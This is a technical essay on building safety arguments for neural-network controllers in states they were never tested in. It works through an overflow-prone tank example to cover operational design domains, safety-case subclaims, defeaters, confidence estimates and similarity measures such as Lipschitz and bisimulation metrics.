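# Safety arguments for learned controllers in states they were never tested in

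## What a learned controller is and why unseen states are the difficulty

A controller repeatedly measures a physical system and acts on it to keep it where its operators want it. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature and an autopilot for an aircraft's altitude. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions, but a learned controller gets its rule from training. The rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. During training, a computer adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until the resulting behaviour scores well. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that training appeals most where good behaviour is hard to write as a rule but easy to score. Nobody can try such a controller in every condition it will meet, so anyone who wants to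 put it into service has to use evidence from the conditions that have been checked to argue that it will be safe in the rest.

### State, policy and closed loop

The state of a system is the set of variables that describes it at one moment, such as speed and altitude for an aircraft. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In the simplest kind, the current state alone determines the action. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) also allows policies that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and policies that use a memory of earlier states.

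Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give the standard notation. At time step t the system is in state x_t, and the policy π picks the action a_t = π(x_t). The dynamics f, which stand for the physics of the controlled system, then produce the next state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t))

The policy then takes the new state as its input, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this arrangement of controller and system a closed loop, and they call the sequence of states it produces a trajectory. The states that must never occur form the unsafe set.

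Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes a learner that acts in an environment, receives positive or negative rewards depending on the effect, and gradually adjusts the model's parameters through trial and error. For physical systems, the environment is nearly always a simulator, because early trial and error causes damage.

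Safety is a property of the whole control loop, so examining single actions cannot establish it. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. The car has not hit anything yet, but a mistake several steps earlier has left it with no action that would avoid the collision.

### A tank with two variables

A small example makes the later arguments easier to check. A tank has two state variables, the liquid level and the feed rate (how fast liquid flows in). Both are scaled so that normal operation runs from 0 to 1. The tank overflows when the level reaches 1.5. At each time step, a neural network reads the two numbers and sets the outlet valve. The feed rate stays constant during a run, so the starting state determines everything that follows.

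The safety margin m of a starting state x is 1.5 minus the highest level L that the tank reaches in the next 100 time steps:

m(x) = 1.5 − max L_t, for t from 0 to 100

If a run from level 0.5 and feed rate 0.5 peaks at level 0.8, that starting state has a margin of 0.7. A margin of zero or less means an overflow. This margin is a simple case of what *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls the robustness of a trajectory, the degree to which it satisfies a stated property. The smaller a positive value is, the closer the trajectory came to a violation.

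The limit of 100 steps matters because a run can end before the tank overflows. Suppose the outlet, fully open, can drain a feed rate of at most 1.2, so at a feed rate of 1.3 the level rises by 0.002 per step. A run that starts at level 0.5 ends at level 0.7, a comfortable 0.8 below the overflow level. If the run continued, the tank would overflow at step 500, whatever the network did.

### What an engineer can and cannot read

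A classical controller for this tank might set the valve opening to 0.5 + 2 × (level − 0.5), cut off at 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open). An engineer can tell from the formula that the valve is fully open from level 0.75 upwards, and that a change of 0.01 in level never moves it by more than 0.02. A modest network for the same job, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,417 weights, and the engineer can learn almost nothing from any one of them. With two inputs, the engineer can still plot the valve opening over the whole range, but that stops working at about three inputs.

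Learned and classical controllers differ here in degree. A classical controller can also fail when the plant behaves unexpectedly, and its engineers test only some states too. But they have an equation that limits how much the controller's behavior can vary between tested states. EASA calls the move to machine learning a "paradigm shift from programming to learning" and says existing methods of development assurance do not cover it, because learned models are opaque and so harder to verify than rule-based software. In its 2024 paper, EASA therefore said it would at first accept no machine-learning components at the two highest levels of criticality, and it left reinforcement learning for later.

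In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a third issue of the paper, which includes reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Binding rules are further off. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed regulation, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them.

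### Safety cases and the meanings of "verified"

In many hazardous industries, the developer must argue in writing that the system is safe. The British Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for the tank filled with water therefore doesn't cover the same tank filled with syrup.

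People use the word "verified" for evidence of very different strength. Some authors reserve it for proof, but engineers who call a starting state verified may mean that they simulated the system from that state or ran the real plant from it. A reader of a safety case has to ask which kind of evidence the engineers have.

Proof is the strongest of these, within its assumptions. Kresse and colleagues call a controller certified safe up to a given number of steps if a calculated set, large enough to contain every state the closed loop could reach in that time, does not touch the unsafe set. If the set calculated for one step fits inside the set for the step before, the result holds for all time. The calculation covers every starting state in a region, including those nobody thought to try. It errs only by overestimating which states can be reached, so a failed proof may mean that the controller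 is dangerous or just that the estimate was too loose.

The weak point of a safety proof is its model of the plant. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires the model to be "conformant", meaning that it may simplify the real system but must allow for every safety-relevant behavior of that system. No theorem establishes that a model of a physical tank is conformant, so someone has to check the model against measurements of the tank.

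Simulation is easier than proof but covers less, because each run follows only one trajectory from one starting state. The simulator can, however, be far more detailed than any model a proof could handle. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats sampling-based failure analysis and formal reachability as separate families of methods. In a typical exercise, *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) used simulation to check a set-based certificate. For each case, it drew 1,000 starting states at random from a permitted region, and every simulated run stayed inside the sets calculated beforehand.

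On their own, 1,000 clean runs are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. Suppose the tank's starting states are spread evenly over the normal range, and every start in one square patch, 0.055 on a side, leads to an overflow. The patch covers 0.3 per cent of the range, so a thousand random starts would miss it about one time in twenty. Corso and colleagues make the general point that one failing run shows that a system is unsafe, while clean runs only raise confidence, and that proving the absence of failures by sampling could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs.

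A physical test removes the doubt about the plant model because it uses the real plant. Physical tests are also slow and expensive, and can be dangerous during development, so engineers run few of them and tend to run them where they already expect success. Each run covers only one starting state, with the valve wear and liquid thickness of that day. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page on assuring autonomous systems, allows tests on the system itself, on a simulator or on a mix of the two. It requires the test data to be separate from the learning data and to cover the operating scenarios well enough.

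### Why nobody can check every state

Level and feed rate are continuous, so even the small tank has infinitely many starting states. The natural response is to test a grid of them. At a spacing of 0.01, the tank's normal range has 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points, which a laptop can simulate within about an hour.

The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With six variables, the same spacing gives 101^6, or about a trillion points, which would take more than thirty years to run at a thousand per second. Six variables is still a small system. The simulated delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues use as their worked example takes 48 range-sensor readings as input, and ten values for each would make 10^48 combinations. That figure overstates the problem because the readings all depend on the positions of the vehicle, its goal, one obstacle and eight hazardous zones,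 which come to 22 coordinates. Ten values for each coordinate still make 10^22 layouts, which would take about 300 million years to run at a million per second.

Disturbances during a run further increase the number of cases to test. Corso and colleagues note that failures are trajectories over time, which makes the space to search "combinatorially large". If the tank's feed rate could take any of ten values at each of 100 steps, a single starting state would have 10^100 possible trajectories.

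Proof avoids this counting by handling whole sets of states together, but it has computational limits of its own. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) thought it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify all parts of an autonomous system, since the computation typically grows exponentially with the system's size. For a broad enough class of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, calculating the reachable states exactly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Simplifying the controller is one way to make verification easier. Kresse and colleagues work with controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and use one action in each, so the verifier need not estimate what a network does across a continuous range, although the plant remains continuous.

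### From checked states to unchecked ones

Since complete coverage is out of reach, every safety case for a learned controller contains, openly or not, some version of this inference:

1. The controller is safe at x.
2. The state x′ is similar to x.
3. So the controller is safe at x′.

The conclusion of such an inference, a transfer claim, does not follow from the two premises alone. It also requires that states as similar as x and x′ cannot differ in outcome by as much as the margin at x. In the tank, the start at level 0.5 has a margin of 0.7, so a start at level 0.52 is safe unless the extra 0.02 can raise the peak by 0.7. That would be very surprising in most tanks, but training alone does not prevent a network from changing its output abruptly, for example by moving the valve from nearly open to nearly shut as the level crosses 0.51. The usual tool for ruling out such changes is a Lipschitz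 constant, which caps how fast an output can change with its input.

Whoever makes the claim has to supply the missing premise. ASEMS applies the same principle to conventional equipment, where a contractor who relies on data from earlier use of a system should show that the data apply to the updated one.

How hard the premise is to support depends on where x′ lies. The easiest case is a gap between verified states. If engineers have run the tank from every grid point at a spacing of 0.1, a start at level 0.55 and feed rate 0.55 has verified neighbours on all sides. A controller can still perform badly in a gap, particularly one that random testing rarely reaches. Imrie and colleagues tested their vehicle in 500 trials with everything placed at random, and it spent an average of 15.5 time steps per mission in hazardous zones, against a limit of 20. In 250 further trials it started 0.2 to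 0.3 metres from the obstacle, which random placement seldom produces, and the average rose to 23.5. The share of missions that reached the goal also fell from 60.8 to 57.6 per cent, below the required 60, though with 250 trials a drop of that size could easily be chance. The limit on time in hazardous zones also seems to apply to each mission, so the average of 15.5 does not show that the vehicle met it.

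Going beyond the verified states is harder, because x′ then has neighbours on only one side. For the tank, this means levels between 1 and 1.5, above normal operation and below overflow. The tank reaches these levels when something has gone wrong, which is when the controller matters most. If training never covered this range, nothing has shaped the network's output there, but the network still outputs a precise valve opening, with no error message. Krasowski and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which agents trained by reinforcement learning struggled in states outside their training range. EASA lists adequate performance on unseen operational data among the main challenges in assuring any learned model.

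A state may also look familiar when the conditions around it have changed. Lv and colleagues study a case in which a controller has a valid proof that it never enters the unsafe set, and a new obstacle appears after deployment. The controller and the physics are the same as before, but the unsafe set has grown, and the old proof does not cover the addition. In the tank, the equivalent might be a lower overflow pipe or an outlet half blocked by scale. With the blocked outlet, a start at level 0.5 and feed rate 0.5 has the same values as one that engineers verified last year, but the tank may overflow.

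A change in conditions is often a change in a variable that the state leaves out. If the state included the degree of blockage, an engineer could see that the blocked tank was far from the verified states. Krasowski and colleagues mention that researchers often enlarge the state in this way, adding safety-relevant dimensions that a classical control engineer would leave out. This helps only with changes that someone has thought of and can measure. Other changes remain outside the state, and any similarity measure that uses only level and feed rate will put a clean tank and a blocked one at a distance of zero when those two values match.

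## Writing the safety claim and the argument beneath it

The top claim of a safety case has to be precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. "The tank controller is safe" is too vague, because it leaves open what counts as harm, from which states, and for how long. An engineer could instead write:

*From any starting state with level and feed rate between 0 and 1, with water in the tank, a clean outlet and a constant feed rate, the level stays below 1.5 for the next 100 time steps and ends at 1 or lower.*

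The hazard is an overflow, the starting states fill a square, and the horizon is 100 steps. The engineer can reuse the claim because of its condition on the final level. If a run ends inside the square, the claim applies again to the next run, so the tank is safe for as long as the feed rate changes only between runs and stays between 0 and 1.

The word "any" makes this a strong claim. If the controller overflows the tank from even 0.3 per cent of starting states, the claim is false, although the weaker claim that at least 99 per cent of randomly chosen starting states are safe still holds.

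If the level sensor is noisy, two runs from the same start can differ, so the claim needs a probability. That probability means little without the horizon. Suppose a time step is one minute and each run is safe with probability 0.9999. A year holds about 5,260 runs, so if they are independent, the chance of at least one overflow in a year is 41 per cent. The probability in the claim is different from the engineers' confidence that the claim is true. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that a failure rate can be part of the claim, while confidence is a judgement about the claim from outside it.

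The conditions attached to a claim can greatly narrow it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but one condition is that it runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, so the goal doesn't cover driving on real roads, however good the evidence is.

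### Drawing up the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the declared range of conditions in which the controller should work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts its parameters into environmental ones such as wind and temperature, operational ones such as altitude and speed, and the health of the system itself. The last group is easy to forget, and for the tank it includes whether the outlet is clean.

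One worked example is a learned component for takeoff. Its specified domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the designers must either exclude them or raise the limit, for example to 0.5. Takeoffs below sea level provide too little data to train a network, so the network's domain starts at sea level and the surrounding software must handle lower airfields. One corner of the specified domain, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, never occurs because no runway is that high.

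Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Developers first describe the users and scenarios, then tabulate the conditions for the whole system. Next they break the system into functions, derive a separate domain for each learned component, and finally choose the network's inputs. Each row of the table includes or excludes a range of one attribute. Developers assume that an attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and must check that assumption later.

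The test case is PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system in which neural networks replace very large tables of advice for pilots. For the network that advises climbing or descending, the domain excludes absolute altitude because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. The limit on that difference follows from the limits on vertical speed and time. Each aircraft climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute and the network covers the next 60 seconds, so aircraft more than 10,000 feet apart vertically cannot meet in that time.

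Two other rows of the table deserve a reviewer's attention because they assume no satellite positioning error and a pilot reaction time of zero seconds. Werner and colleagues follow earlier research in setting the reaction time to zero, but taken strictly, that value excludes every flight with a human pilot from the domain. At the highest closing speed, a pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses about 830 feet of separation.

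Werner and colleagues list 16 attributes in their domain for the network that advises turns, compared with six in an earlier domain for the same task. The earlier list left out the type of aircraft, so a helicopter would have counted as inside the domain. It also left out how sharply the aircraft can turn, which affects what advice is best. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that a table of ranges cannot express conditions that link several parameters or depend on time. For example, an engineer could not use such a table to allow a high level in the tank only when the feed rate is low.

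### Sorting the states

Once the domain is fixed, the engineers can decide which kind of argument to use for each state. Suppose they simulate the tank from the 121 points of a grid with a spacing of 0.1. These are the verified states. The safety claim for every other starting state in the square depends on a transfer claim, and since 121 points have no area, those other states make up practically the whole domain. Only a proof that covers whole regions would reduce the area that depends on transfer.

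States outside the square need a barrier instead of an argument from similarity. A limiter in the supply pipe can exclude feed rates above 1. For high levels, suppose the smallest margin among the verified states is 0.3, so no verified run rises above 1.2. If the level exceeds 1.2, a monitor can hand control to a simple backup that opens the outlet fully. This arrangement is called run-time assurance.

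### The five subclaims

A safety case that relies on transfer needs five subclaims beneath its top claim:

1. Fidelity: the verified states are safe in the real system and not only in the model.
2. Similarity: the similarity measure tracks safety, so that states it places close together have similar margins.
3. Coverage: every state in the domain is close enough to a verified one.
4. Containment: operation stays in the domain.
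5. Detection: if operation leaves the domain, a person or a monitor notices in time to prevent harm.

The subclaims about fidelity, similarity and coverage all rely on the same safety margin, so an engineer who assesses each one separately can easily count that margin twice. No start in the tank's square is more than 0.071 from the nearest grid point, which is half the diagonal of a grid cell. With a margin of at least 0.3 at every grid point, the argument holds if the margin changes by less than 4.2 per unit of distance. If the simulator can underestimate the real peak by 0.1, only 0.2 of the margin is left, and the permitted rate falls to 2.8.

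The evidence for fidelity is a comparison of real and simulated runs from the same starting states. The strongest defeater (a specific reason this step of the argument might be false) is that the two may agree in the easy states people were willing to test but differ near the limit. For example, a real valve might need five steps to open, while the simulated valve opens at once. Real runs from a level of 0.3 would hardly show the difference, because the valve is barely needed there. The real tests should therefore include the grid points with the smallest margins.

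To support the similarity claim, engineers can compare the margins of many pairs of nearby starts, or derive a limit on how fast the margin can change. Neither kind of evidence holds if the measure leaves out a relevant variable. In the takeoff example, Kaakai and colleagues imagine that the designers left out air temperature. A takeoff at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet then gets the response that suits Mach 0.225. The figures are only illustrative, since no weather changes the speed of sound by a third, but both points lie well inside the declared domain and neither looks unusual. A partly blocked outlet has the same effect in the tank example.

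If the verified states form a grid, engineers can calculate the greatest distance from any state to a verified one. States taken from training runs or operating logs may cluster, so having many of them proves little about coverage. For example, ten thousand logged starts near level 0.5 include none close to the corner at level 1 and feed rate 1. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, note that agents meet some states too rarely in training, and that the states met in deployment can follow a different distribution. They label the states that their bounds leave undecided "tentatively unsafe" and train the agent further on them. This may well improve the controller, but it also produces a new one, so the engineers have to repeat the runs they made with the old one.

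Evidence for containment comes from operating records and from physical limits such as the pipe limiter. Containment failed for the cargo aircraft because the declared domain was narrower than their real service. It could fail for the tank if a maintenance crew fitted a larger pump and removed the limiter. Even a feed rate that stays between 0 and 1 can break the claim if it jumps during a run, because every verified run held it constant.

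The evidence for detection is mostly about timing. The tank's level rises by 0.02 per step for each unit by which the feed rate exceeds the outflow. If the network wrongly shuts the outlet when the feed rate is 1, the level climbs from 1.2 to 1.5 in 15 steps. If the monitor needs two steps to react and the valve another five to open, the level reaches about 1.34 and then falls, because the open outlet can drain at a rate of 1.2.

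With the outlet half blocked, the same backup fails. The outlet drains only 0.6, the level keeps rising by 0.008 per step after the valve opens, and the tank overflows 20 steps later. The monitor detects the high level in time, but nobody notices the blockage in time to clear it. Kaakai and colleagues explain that this problem is hard to fix because if designers could detect such a change during operation, they would already have made the variable part of the domain. In this case, a backup that also shuts off the feed would work whether or not the outlet is blocked.

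### Six stages and a delivery vehicle

AMLAS-RL, the method Imrie and colleagues apply to their simulated delivery vehicle, is a six-stage process for building a safety case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) suits networks trained on fixed datasets, and AMLAS-RL adapts it to reinforcement learning. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. After a failure, the team returns to an earlier stage.

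The first stage sets the scope and the safety requirements. A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in the hazardous zones, added up over a mission, could put the vehicle's cargo at substantial risk. A crash also endangers the people who recover the vehicle. The team arrived at three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches its goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6. It starts with 250 units and uses one per step.
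- It spends no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones.
- It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The second stage translates system requirements into requirements on the learned component. Here the requirements stay the same, because the component has complete control of the vehicle. In the third stage, AMLAS-RL produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of the datasets that ordinary AMLAS would produce. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.

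In the fourth stage, training, the vehicle earned reward for getting closer to the goal, lost 0.1 for time in a hazardous zone and lost 10 for a collision. In 1,000 internal trials with everything placed at random, it reached the goal 60.2 per cent of the time, hit the obstacle in 7.56 per cent of trials and spent an average of 15.94 time units in hazardous zones. The developers judged that it met the requirements and passed it on. In the fifth stage, the verification team ran its own random trials, the trials that started near the obstacle, and a mathematical check. The sixth stage, which the vehicle never properly reached, involves testing the component inside the complete system and logging its errors. The team may then add an override that replaces dangerous actions.

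The verification stage was useful for finding a weakness near the obstacle that the average from the developers' random tests had hidden, and Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the third stage. It is much less useful as support for claims about untested states. Even the average success rate in the verification team's random trials, 60.8 per cent, has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be below 60 per cent.

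For the mathematical check, the team used 5,000 trials to estimate a Markov model, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next one. The program PRISM then calculated from the model that the chance of success was 60.4 per cent. If the model's probabilities are simply the observed frequencies, the calculated chance of success from a random start equals the share of the 5,000 trials that succeeded. The calculation adds no information about untried layouts, and the margin of error is still 1.4 points.

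The model also contains a transfer claim that nobody defends. It describes a situation by the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the hazardous zones, but not its distance from the goal. A vehicle right beside its goal and one on the far side of the area can therefore count as the same state, although their chances of success differ greatly. The printed formulas also swap two codes, using the collision code in the property for success and the success code in the property for collisions. The results suggest that the team checked the right properties, but a reviewer should ask for confirmation.

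The example has large gaps when measured against the five subclaims. It assumes fidelity, treating the simulator as a perfect model of the vehicle and its surroundings. It states no similarity measure, so coverage means only that the trials were random. It leaves containment and detection to the deployment stage. The evidence supports a claim about average performance over random layouts in the simulator, but it does not show that any particular untested layout is safe. AMLAS-RL's verification plan has room for such an argument, but a team has to supply it.

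### Recording doubts

Reviewers need a way to keep track of objections like these. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) attaches each one to the part of the argument it attacks. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases that aims for confidence that no credible new information would overturn. A doubt may start as vaguely as "there is something wrong here". Someone then refines it into a specific defeater and investigates. Until the investigation is finished, the claim under attack counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim.

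If investigation shows that a defeater is true, the engineers must change the argument, the system or both, unless they can show that the remaining risk is insignificant. If the defeater is false, they keep the refutation on file for later reviewers with the same worry. In the tank example, "the outlet may be partly blocked" is true of any outlet where scale builds up. The engineers could add a flow meter and use its readings to challenge the defeater, but a reviewer could then raise doubts about the meter.

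In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that people document defeaters inconsistently and seldom in a form that an outsider could audit. They warn that a team could use such records to game an audit and project false confidence. From the papers they derived 16 criteria for a standard record, including who raised the doubt, under what conditions it applies, what risk remains, and what should cause someone to reopen it. The conditions for reopening matter most for a transfer claim, since a refutation based on a clean outlet no longer holds once scale builds up in the outlet. Gohar and colleagues have tried their cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

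### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose the engineers are 95 per cent confident in each of the five subclaims. The cautious calculation adds the five doubts of 5 per cent each, which leaves at least 75 per cent confidence in the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this as a general rule, because the result falls with every layer of any large argument. They choose the calculation according to how the subclaims relate to each other.

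Suppose the engineers have 95 per cent confidence in each subclaim of a transfer argument. Fidelity, similarity and coverage must all hold, so their doubts add up to 15 per cent. Containment and detection must both fail for harm to occur. If they fail independently, their joint doubt is 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent, and overall confidence is about 85 per cent. However, a blocked outlet takes the tank out of its domain and also escapes notice. If one cause can defeat both subclaims, the engineers can count on only 95 per cent for the pair, and overall confidence falls to 80 per cent. The difference depends on whether the monitor can miss the same changes as the people who drew up the domain.

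Such calculations can go badly wrong. In an older method that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85 to 0.01 per cent, but confidence in safety fell only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent. They avoid this by multiplying by the confidence in conditions such as completeness, and by doing no arithmetic until reviewers have accepted the logic and dealt with the defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that confidence was difficult to quantify but that trying could improve the case. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) and found a gap between the published methods and what practitioners need.

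### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents her criticism alongside Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

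Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls that a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case. The point about bias is harder to dismiss. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the claim that teams write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

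The usual reply is to make disagreement part of the work. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts deliberately and investigate them vigorously, and they compare defeaters to falsification in science. This is sensible, but their report covers how to record and assess defeaters and leaves the systematic search for them to other work. A team that didn't think of a blocked outlet when it defined the domain may also miss it when listing defeaters.

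Independent testing probably matters more than the notation used for the safety argument. In the vehicle example, the developers found nothing wrong in 1,000 trials, but a separate team with its own plan found the problem in 250. The tank's engineers could likewise give the simulator to colleagues who had no part in the design and ask them to make the simulated tank overflow.

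## Choosing a measure of similarity between states

A similarity measure can carry a safety claim only if a small distance between two states limits the difference between their safety margins. Write d(x, x′) for the distance between two starting states. For each distance r, engineers must know an allowance h(r) such that:

if d(x, x′) ≤ r, then |m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ h(r)

Every start within r of a verified state is then safe if the verified state's margin exceeds h(r). The usual allowance is h(r) = K × r, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. For example, this condition would hold for the tank's grid with a spacing of 0.1 for any K below 4.2.

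This requires more than continuity. If the margin is only continuous, it changes little over a short enough distance, but that distance can vary from state to state and may be unknown. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, compare measures by the kind of continuity each supports, starting with two extremes. If every pair of distinct states is at distance 1, any function is continuous, but no state has close neighbours, so nothing known about one state transfers to another. If all states are at distance 0, everything would transfer, but only constant functions are continuous.

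A distance that looks sensible may not satisfy the condition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar condition for distances between whole tasks, and warns that it is "not automatic" and may fail where tasks differ by abrupt structural changes.

### Three starts in the tank

Suppose the trained network steers the level towards 0.5, except that between feed rates of 0.55 and 0.59 it has learned to shut the valve. No point of the 0.1 grid lies in that band, so the verified runs look fine. Consider three starts, with no backup controller:

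- The reference start has level 0.5 and feed rate 0.60. The level stays at 0.5, so the margin is 1.0.
- The overflow start has level 0.5 and feed rate 0.58. The valve stays shut, the level climbs by 0.0116 per step, and the tank overflows at step 87. The margin is 0.
- The low start has level 0.1 and feed rate 0.60. The tank fills to 0.5 in 34 steps and stays there, so the margin is again 1.0.

The first two starts are only 0.02 apart but lie on opposite sides of a switching point. The low start is 0.4 from the reference start but just as safe.

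Some switching points are harmless. Suppose that, at a feed rate of 0.60, a different network shuts the valve when the level is below 0.51 and opens it fully when the level is above. From a level of 0.50, the tank rises for one step to 0.512 and then drains. From 0.52, it drains at once. The peaks differ by only 0.008 because the level crosses the switching point during the run, so the valve opens in both runs. A constant feed rate never crosses a switching point in this way. Engineers should therefore look for smoothness in the margin rather than in the controller. They have no alternative if the valve can only be open or shut, because a continuous deterministic policy with separate, discrete actions must take the same action everywhere on a connected state space, as Le Lan and colleagues prove.

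### Distance in scaled physical variables

The simplest measure adds up the differences in each variable:

d(x, x′) = √( Σ ((x_i − x′_i) / s_i)² )

Here s_i is the change in variable i that counts as one unit. The measure takes little computation, needs no model and is easy for a reviewer to check. It assumes that the margin varies smoothly with the listed variables and that the list includes every relevant one. The overflow start violates the first assumption.

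A common refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the covariance matrix Σ of the recorded data:

d(x, x′) = √( (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′) )

If level and feed rate usually rise together, Mahalanobis distance treats a high level with a low feed rate as far from normal, even when each value is ordinary. This helps detect unfamiliar states, though how much depends on what has changed. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 and 0.90 in two tests where the usual correlations broke down, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for a detector built on time-series features. When the system's dynamics changed in scale, the time-series detector did better, scoring 0.92 to Mahalanobis distance's 0.84. None of these scores measures safety. A variable that hardly moved in the data gets a large weight in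 the Mahalanobis distance whether or not it affects the margin.

### Distance between trajectories

Engineers can instead compare what happens after the two starts. For the tank, a suitable measure is the largest gap between the two levels at any step:

D(x, x′) = max |L_t − L′_t|, for t from 0 to 100

This measure meets the condition with K = 1, whatever the controller does. At every step L_t and L′_t differ by at most D, so the peaks of the two runs also differ by at most D.

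Calculating D, however, requires the run from x′ that the transfer claim was meant to replace. To avoid that run, engineers need to know in advance a limit on how fast trajectories separate. For example, if the gap between two states grows by at most 2 per cent per step, an initial gap of 0.02 stays below 0.15 for 100 steps. No such limit holds across the edge of the faulty band. The measure can also be too strict. It puts the low start 0.4 from the reference start, although their peaks are the same.

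### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric treats two states as close if they have similar immediate costs and lead to similar next states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup first presented in 2004, introduced it for Markov decision processes. In these models, the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, and each step earns a reward. For a fixed controller, with a safety cost c in place of the reward, the metric is the solution of:

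d(x, x′) = |c(x) − c(x′)| + γ W(P_x, P_x′; d)

P_x is the probability distribution of the next state after x. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance d that turns one distribution into the other. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) notes that total variation, a common alternative, puts two certain outcomes at distance 1 unless they are identical. That is too crude here, because next levels of 0.500 and 0.501 would count as completely different.

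Since d appears on both sides of the formula, a computer starts with all distances set to zero and applies the formula repeatedly. After n rounds, the error is at most γⁿC/(1 − γ), where C is the largest possible difference in cost. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, this bound falls below 0.01 after 917 rounds.

The metric is useful because it limits differences in V, the expected total of discounted future costs. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) proves this for a fixed policy. In the notation used here, the result is:

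|V(x) − V(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

That limits the expected cost but not yet the safety margin. To connect the two in the tank, let the cost be 1 at the step when the tank overflows, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. An overflow within 100 steps then adds at least γ¹⁰⁰ to the total, so its probability is at most V/γ¹⁰⁰. With γ = 0.99, γ¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. In a tank without noise, any starting state at a distance of less than 0.37 from one that never overflows is therefore safe for 100 steps.

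The measured distance between states depends heavily on γ. The overflow start is γ⁸⁷ from the reference start, which is 0.42 for γ = 0.99 but only 0.0001 for γ = 0.9. At the lower value, an overflow 87 steps away has almost no effect on the measure.

| Measure | Reference to overflow start | Reference to low start |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in safety margin | 1.0 | 0 |
| Distance in level and feed rate | 0.02 | 0.4 |
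| Largest gap between trajectories | 1.0 | 0.4 |
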